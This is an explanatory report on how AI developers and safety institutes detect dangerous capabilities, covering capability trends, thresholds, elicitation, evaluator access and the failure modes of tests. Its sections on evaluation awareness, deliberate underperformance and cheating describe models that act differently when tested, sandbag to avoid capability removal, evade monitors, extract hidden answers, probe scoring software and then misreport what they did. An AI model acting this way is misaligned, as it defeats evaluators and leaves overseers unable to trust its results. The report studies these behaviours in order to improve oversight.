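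In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since performed well above both trends. The institute said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Because they came from rival companies, a peculiarity of one model family is an unlikely explanation.

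The revision greatly shortens the expected lead time. If a dangerous capability lies three doublings above the current frontier, it was 24 months away on the November estimate but only 14 months away on the February estimate.

Leaving out any single model moves the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When AISI fitted METR's data on software tasks in the same way, it got 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested 291 tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The groups agree that the doubling time is a matter of months and has shortened.

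The trend line's position is much less certain than its slope. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that difference equals ten months of progress. The budget can also affect the slope. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap on computation changes how fast the frontier appears to move. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens for its trend so that models from different dates would be comparable, and accepted that this understates what recent models can do.

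#### When models outgrow the tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. METR, which developed the method, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. If the model succeeds at almost every task, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

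Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so one extra success or failure changes the observed success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. A month of working time, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it could take more than a year to grow from 16 hours to a month, and METR could not track that growth with its current tasks.

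AISI ran into the same problem at shorter task lengths. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

AISI's blog listed no newer reading in this series by 26 October 2026. In December the institute reported on Zero Energy instead, and said that cyber progress during the year had outpaced its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The forecasts were repeatedly too low, whereas random errors should sometimes make them too high, so planners who use these trends have reason to allow for less time than the central estimate gives.

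When the most capable closed models gain a dangerous capability, it is an early sign that open-weight models may gain it too. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks when AISI compared them in July 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) relied on this lag in December 2026 when it said that capability comparable to the Zero Energy results would likely reach open models during 2027.

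### Predictions from smaller models and checkpoints

All the signals described so far require a finished model. To warn of a dangerous capability before a large training run ends, developers have to predict it from smaller models or from unfinished versions of the same model.

The performance of smaller models can sometimes predict what a larger one will be able to do. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The same report includes a counterexample, a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if the bet turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did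 very well.

Forecasting from small models suits abilities that those models already have to some degree. It is little help when they all score zero, as they usually do on capabilities dangerous enough to worry about. A forecast based only on the size of the training run also leaves out step-by-step reasoning and better tools around the model, which account for much of the recent progress.

Testing checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training, avoids some of the guesswork because they are early versions of the model itself. According to METR, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a checkpoint if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Microsoft runs a lighter "leading indicator assessment" during the first phase of training, after it and again before deployment. Testing a checkpoint can still give misleading results if training continues.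 The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second range that no model had solved before.

### Do capabilities arrive abruptly?

Precursors give no warning if a capability goes from absent to complete between one test and the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases where this appeared to happen. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On arithmetic, for instance, performance stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then improved sharply.

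In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, its score on an answer of n digits is about pⁿ. As p rises steadily, the score stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

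The same arithmetic applies to a 32-step attack. Suppose a model completes each step with the same probability and stops at its first failure:

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 73% |

The table is roughly right, even though real steps differ in difficulty. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones and finished 3 attempts in 10, and both figures fall between the second and third rows. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have missed that a model was already halfway there, and the success would have looked sudden. Hong's trial was similar in that few novices completed the workflow and most of the information came from the individual tasks.

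This supports premise 1, but an early warning system needs the smooth metrics beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues found them after the fact, for abilities that everyone already knew to look for. The harm is also often all-or-nothing. A network may be fine if its attacker completes 31 of 32 steps, so a smooth rise in skill can still produce an abrupt rise in damage.

Scoring also can't explain every surprise. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke from a trend in task length, a fairly fine measure, though the ceiling on AISI's tasks makes the size of the break uncertain. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. A setup error gave all the models more initial access than AISI intended, but it doesn't obviously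 explain the difference between them. The most defensible view is that cyber capabilities have precursors because an attack has many steps that testers can count separately. It is unclear how far this applies to capabilities without such steps.

### Where companies put the alarm

The first company policies tied warnings to the size of the training run. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and a sixfold safety buffer between the warning level and the dangerous capability. If a model passes the warning level just after a test, the next test comes at four times that compute and the dangerous capability at six times, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

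These intervals were based on the assumption that danger grows with compute. METR quotes a later version of Anthropic's policy, which kept the factor of four and added a six-month limit for improvements made after the main training run, because the company had no metric for them. A cyber time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 2.4-fold in six months.

Google DeepMind replaced the fixed intervals with a rule tied more closely to the purpose of early warning. Its framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimal abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. In the February 2025 version, "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold that shows when a model may reach such a level before the next round of tests. The right threshold therefore depends on how often the company tests and how fast models improve. If tests run every three months and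 a model's time horizon doubles every 8 months, the threshold should be 77% of the dangerous level. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it should be 64%, and allowing time to respond would lower it further. A company that sets the threshold once and never updates it will lose its buffer as progress accelerates.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development.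 Reaching High also serves as an early warning of Critical. In cybersecurity, a Codex model reached High in February 2026, about seven months before Astra reached Critical in September.

OpenAI has an informal alarm between the levels, which is to state that it "cannot rule out" the higher one, as it did for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company took the same approach for biology in 2025.

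Astra is at Critical, the top level of OpenAI's cyber scale, so there is no higher level it could approach and trigger another warning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model at High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). That category has one level above High.

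Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its revised policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned protections, and Risk Reports, which assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together and are due every three to six months. The revision also dropped the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models easily passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. A Risk Report can include all of this evidence, even where it conflicts, but it replaces a fixed threshold with the company's own judgement.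 With three to six months between reports, that judgement can be a full doubling behind the models.

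## Why a test can understate what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring the ability out. Both cases produce the same low score, so a tester who treats every failure as inability will fail to give a warning when one is needed. Premise 2, that tests bring out what the model can do, can be false for several reasons. Testers may give the model poor tools or too little computation. The model may recognise the test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. It may also cheat, which makes the result hard to score.

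### Weak elicitation

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual elicitation techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it write several answers and pick the best, or place it in a scaffold, a program that lets it act, look at the result and try again. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in training would have.

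The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported in 2025 how often at least one of 30 attempts at a cyber task succeeded. OpenAI used 12 attempts for cyber tasks, but often only one for tests of AI self-improvement. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 79% with 30 attempts (1 − 0.95³⁰), 46% with 12 and 5% with one.

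#### The cap on computation

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. For a long time the cap had little effect on the accuracy of the results, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular from March 2026, reports that this began to change with models from November 2025, which made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

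A token cap lowers a model's measured performance most on long tasks. In cyber and software tests, AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a cap below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of frontier models, meaning the length of task they complete with 80% success, rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

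A gap of that size can be larger than the entire safety buffer. Suppose a cyber capability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 14 hours and a company sets its alarm at a quarter of that, 3.5 hours. With the lower cap, testers would measure 2 hours for a model that had already reached the dangerous level, and the company would get no warning. The lower cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which is enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9.

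McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They allowed six models much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks, summarized the models' earlier work so the models could keep going, and let them resubmit answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
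|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

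The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. But HealthBench scores hardly moved even when the budget grew 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. Results from Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, since resubmitting answers added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. An attacker's software gets this feedback at once, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while someone growing a virus may wait days for it. Low caps therefore probably understate cyber capabilities more than biological ones, although none of these benchmarks tests dangerous biology.

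The remedy is to test at several token budgets and publish the score at each. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. All ten models that AISI ran on its suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. If the score levels off at a low value, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, more computation of the same kind probably won't help. This is about the strongest evidence of inability a test can give, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or another way of spending the tokens might still raise the score.

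With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a government institute can afford. But success rises by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a single attempt at a week-long task could cost thousands of dollars. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computation by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

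Researchers disagree about how fast the problem is growing. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older models do. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, but does find that the largest useful budget keeps growing. Either way, a budget that was enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

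#### Refusals and craft

More computation does not help if the model declines the task. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI staff searched the institute's past test runs and found some "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without plainly saying no. Developers can prevent most refusals by giving testers a version without the usual guardrails, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

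AISI wrote its protocol to make elicitation less haphazard. Researchers choose a baseline and a method of analysis beforehand, run a pilot, fix major failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They record both what worked and what didn't. They also keep test questions out of the material they use to tune the model or its prompts, since a leak would inflate the score. AISI still describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and researchers who follow the protocol can't rule out that someone will later find a better prompt.

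How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on which attackers they want to imitate. Attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing power, and AISI uses elicitation experiments to imitate particular kinds. If a model can plan an attack only inside an elaborate system of cooperating agents, that is evidence of a threat from well-funded groups, but much weaker evidence of one from amateurs.

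### Evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This mainly undermines reassuring results about propensity, or how a model tends to behave, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Capability results are less affected, since a model can know that it is being tested and still do its best. But a model must be able to recognise tests to underperform only in them.

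The simplest measurement is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written output, which misses everything it doesn't write down. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it works, for patterns associated with being in a test. Anthropic used both methods on Claude Mythos Preview. According to published notes on the model's system card (the safety report that a developer issues with a model), the activations pointed to awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The breakdown by turn, meaning a single response within a conversation, was:

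| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Clear signs appeared in 7.6% of turns, but a tester who read only the model's words would have noticed them in 1.1%, or about one in seven of those turns.

Anthropic has since reported awareness of being tested in other models, and wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized this awareness significantly more often than earlier models had. In Mythos 5, it found rates of awareness and of reasoning about being graded that were "significant, and not always verbalized". The effects on behaviour seemed modest in Opus 4.8, though Anthropic considered the trend worth watching.

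OpenAI reports a related behavior called "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a task will be graded or monitored instead of only working on the task. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The company measures metagaming only in written reasoning, so its figures miss any that the model doesn't write down, just as a count of spoken awareness misses awareness the model doesn't express. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

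#### Can testers remove the awareness?

Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by suppressing the relevant activations, then repeated its behavioural tests. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and the other results changed little. The obvious interpretation is that the model would be somewhat easier to misuse in real life than in the tests. Anthropic suggests another possibility, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to check. The method is also incomplete, because it reduced the awareness the model put into words but, by some measures, barely reduced its unspoken awareness.

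Another remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But realism is hard to maintain. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was running, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

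If testers could reliably detect a model's awareness of being tested, they could leave out the affected transcripts. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 transcripts, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Discarding 29% of the transcripts raises that limit only to about 0.4%. A large set of tests can therefore still be useful when the rate of awareness is 29%, and Anthropic did judge the rate low enough, together with other evidence, for a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how Mythos Preview behaves in unusual cases. The calculation fails if awareness is concentrated in the most alarming scenarios, which seems likely because scenarios in which a model could do something terrible also tend to look most like tests.

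### Deliberate underperformance

Models have sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, in staged settings. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5 goals that conflicted with doing well. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than OpenAI's older model o3, and the wording of the goal made a large difference. There is little evidence of sandbagging outside such settings. The AISI staff who found soft refusals in past test runs, across many models and tasks, found no overt sign of it.

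AISI staged a game between two teams to find out whether testers would notice sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other three were harmless decoys, some with odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which was which.

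The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, the team classified two of the five correctly.

Methods that relied only on the models' outputs mostly failed. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, did better, but the decoys' habits set off false alarms. Further training worked best. Every sandbagging model recovered its full performance after training on a single correct answer from the test. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging.

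This is better news for early warning than the result of the game suggests. Testers who want to know what a model can do need the recovered score, and they can get it without establishing whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training for now. Detection still matters because a model that hides ability may be deceptive in other ways, as AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

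The remedy requires a correct demonstration, which is hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks and perhaps impossible for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. Training on related tests instead didn't work reliably. Testers also need permission to train the model, which outside organisations often don't get. The two sandbagging models in the game were built from the same open-weight model, and people had trained them to sandbag. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan in writing, or harder, because it might resist the training. With so few models and only one blue team, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate.

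Written reasoning has since become a less dependable clue. In tests designed to push Astra into evading OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without being detected. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can do so but little evidence that it is inclined to. They still make it less reassuring to find no sandbagging in a model's transcripts, because the search may have missed it.

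### Cheating

A model cheats when it reaches a task's goal by a shortcut that is against the rules or outside the task's scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports attempts to cheat by every model examined and in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked machines other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

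AISI found these cases of cheating by having another language model read the record of each run. It treats the rates as lower bounds, since that model may miss some cases. When asked, the tested models didn't consistently report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though in some cases it considered whether an action would be cheating before the model went ahead. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand, and as far as the institute knows, no successful cheat has inflated a published result. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has run into the same problem and built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

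#### Three scores for one model

The most damaging case so far came in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (50% success) | 95% interval |
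|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

Cheating can push a score either way because it hides whether the model could have done the task honestly. If testers count a cheat as a success, they may credit the model with a task it couldn't have done honestly. If they count it as a failure, they assume the model couldn't have done the task, when it may only have found a quicker route. Leaving the run out removes data on the tasks where the model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which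 is why the middle interval is so wide.

Testers can sometimes close the loophole and rerun the task to see whether the model can solve it legitimately. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after its improved detection software flagged 11 problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. With the leaked answers blocked, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so scoring all 11 as failures would have understated their ability and scoring them all as successes would have overstated it. The correction changed the score by only a quarter of a percentage point because the flagged problems were a tiny part of the test. The scoring of cheats mattered more for METR, which had few long tasks and many cheats. Repairing and rerunning tasks also takes time that testers may not have before a release, and a model may find another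 loophole in the repaired version.

A model in a cybersecurity test may also fail the assigned task but break into the scoring software. Testers who record only a failure then discard evidence of the hacking ability they are looking for.

Even without a reliable value, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in capabilities. That inference is reasonable, but the test is meant to reveal a break from the trend, and because it had stopped working, METR had to rely on the trend instead.

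AISI thinks the more fundamental fix would be to train models not to cheat. Astra's clean record in the honeypot test suggests that OpenAI may have made progress on this. But METR warned in June, before Astra was public, that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could itself be a cause for concern, because models might have learned to evade detection. Astra's better behaviour came with less revealing reasoning, so outside observers can't easily tell whether it has learned not to cheat or to evade detection.

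### What a negative result is worth

A model's failure on a test sets no strict upper bound on its ability, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, but it can still be good evidence that the model lacks the ability. How good depends on how likely the test was to catch it. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and the test gives no false positives. If the test would catch the capability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers that probability to 9%. If it would catch the capability half the time, the probability falls to 33%, and if it would catch it 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

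A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, even if the test is otherwise sound. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition. If all five attempts fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Failing all of 100 attempts lowers that limit to 3%, but an attacker who makes 30 attempts with a 3% chance each still has a 60% chance of at least one success.

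A strong negative result would come from testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with good tools and a budget large enough that increasing it no longer improves performance. Where a correct demonstration exists, testers would train the model on it first. They would then read the transcripts to learn why each run failed, such as whether the model ran out of tokens halfway through a sound plan or never understood the problem. A second team with its own tools should get the same result. In 2024, AISI published a template for using such evidence in a safety case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

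Testers could also measure their own sensitivity, the number missing from Bova and colleagues' formulas, with a method like the auditing game. Someone would hide known abilities in models, and the testers would apply their usual methods without knowing about them. The share of hidden abilities they found would be an estimate of the share of real ones they would catch. This estimate would replace a guess, though it would be imperfect because planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

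Without such a figure, it is sensible to leave a margin for what testers have missed. METR (2024) did this in an early protocol, intended "only as a conservative early warning", and expected that experience with each new generation of models would reveal risks nobody had thought of.

Negative results also go out of date. As tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve, ordinary attackers can eventually match the effort that only a well-funded institute could afford at the time of the test. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test with the new tools and restrict access if the result changes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a finding that it lacks a capability has to hold against every elicitation method invented later.

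## Who can test a model, how deeply and how early

Testers can make a negative result more trustworthy by removing the model's refusals, training it on a correct answer or raising its token budget. For a closed model, the first two require the developer's cooperation, and without it an outside tester is limited to whatever access the company offers. Premise 3, that a competent tester gets access early enough, therefore depends on what companies agree to provide and, since 2026, on what governments want them to hold back.

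### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. They then combine these parts into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

At AL1, testers have black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside it. They still get much more than an ordinary customer does. The company gives them a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, snapshots from earlier in training, and the model's written reasoning, and lets them turn off the input and output filters. This makes them less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. The company also tells them which dangerous topics were in the training data and whether its own tests gave conflicting results.

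Black-box testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). AL2 adds access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The tester can add these up over a dangerous answer to calculate its probability in a single pass, but only for a wording chosen beforehand. Log-probabilities also make scores less noisy, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. AL2 also lets testers train the model on their own data, the method that worked best in AISI's sandbagging game.

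AL3 is white-box access. Testers can read and alter the model's activations, train it towards their own objective and examine its filters directly. They also see the company's full test reports and transcripts, along with a detailed breakdown of the training data. That breakdown could expose some false alarms, since a high score is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability if the answers were in the training data.

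| Level | What testers can do | Errors it mainly prevents | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query versions without refusals or filters, and read the model's reasoning | Refusals that look like inability | A tester could misuse the unrestricted version |
| AL2 | Also train the model, see token probabilities and change how it samples answers | Hidden abilities, and noisy scores that mislead in either direction | Leaks about the model's design or about ways around its safeguards |
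| AL3 | Also work with activations and filters, and read full internal results | Dangers that testing by inputs and outputs misses, and flaws in the company's own tests | Reverse engineering, in the worst case recovery of the parameters |

Testers get at least 20 business days at all three levels, and longer at AL3. The figure comes from the European Union's code of practice, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels as an interpretation of that requirement.

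Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible today. Companies can keep the parameters on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, log what testers do and bind them with confidentiality agreements. This seems right technically. But they base their claim that AL2 is the state of the art on separate cases, some from 2022 and 2023, in which companies let outsiders train a model, adjust its sampling or see its token probabilities. These cases don't establish that any tester has had full AL2 access at once.

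### What testers have been given

In 2025 Anthropic gave outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a week, according to the system cards that Charnock and colleagues cite. For Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week. That is at most a quarter of the time at the lowest access level. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

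The same evaluators sometimes had deeper access than the short time suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic showed UK AISI and the US centre several versions of their safeguards and explained how these worked and where they had known weaknesses. The companies shared less about their own tests. OpenAI told METR, for instance, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A company can easily make such a statement, but the tester cannot check it. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

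Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, a tester who sees token probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision. But extra documents help little if the tester has no time to read them. More time also can't replace every kind of access, since a black-box tester can't see activations however long the test lasts.

Long access also has a drawback, because the model may change during testing. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated corporate attack twice as often as the earlier one. If a company gives testers a month of access, they may therefore be testing a weaker model than the one it releases, unless it also lets them repeat the decisive tests at the end.

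### Agreements that nobody has to keep

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

The US centre, called CAISI until the autumn of 2026, works on the same voluntary basis. OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated with it since the Biden administration. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the American and British institutes models to test before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Under the best documented of these arrangements, Microsoft is to work with CAISI on more systematic adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows, and with UK AISI on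 evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. AISI announced the Microsoft partnership on 5 May and had already signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its blog lists no agreement with xAI.

IT Pro's account includes neither a minimum testing time nor a level of access. Those terms largely determine what a test can find, so a company could comply with an agreement of this kind while giving testers only four days of black-box access.

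Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, removed the section of its website that described the American agreements and gave no explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes the removal to White House officials, who wanted the announcement taken down while they completed an executive order on AI.

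#### The framework of 3 August

The executive order asks developers to let the government see powerful new models before releasing them publicly. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating new models and would discuss it with the companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

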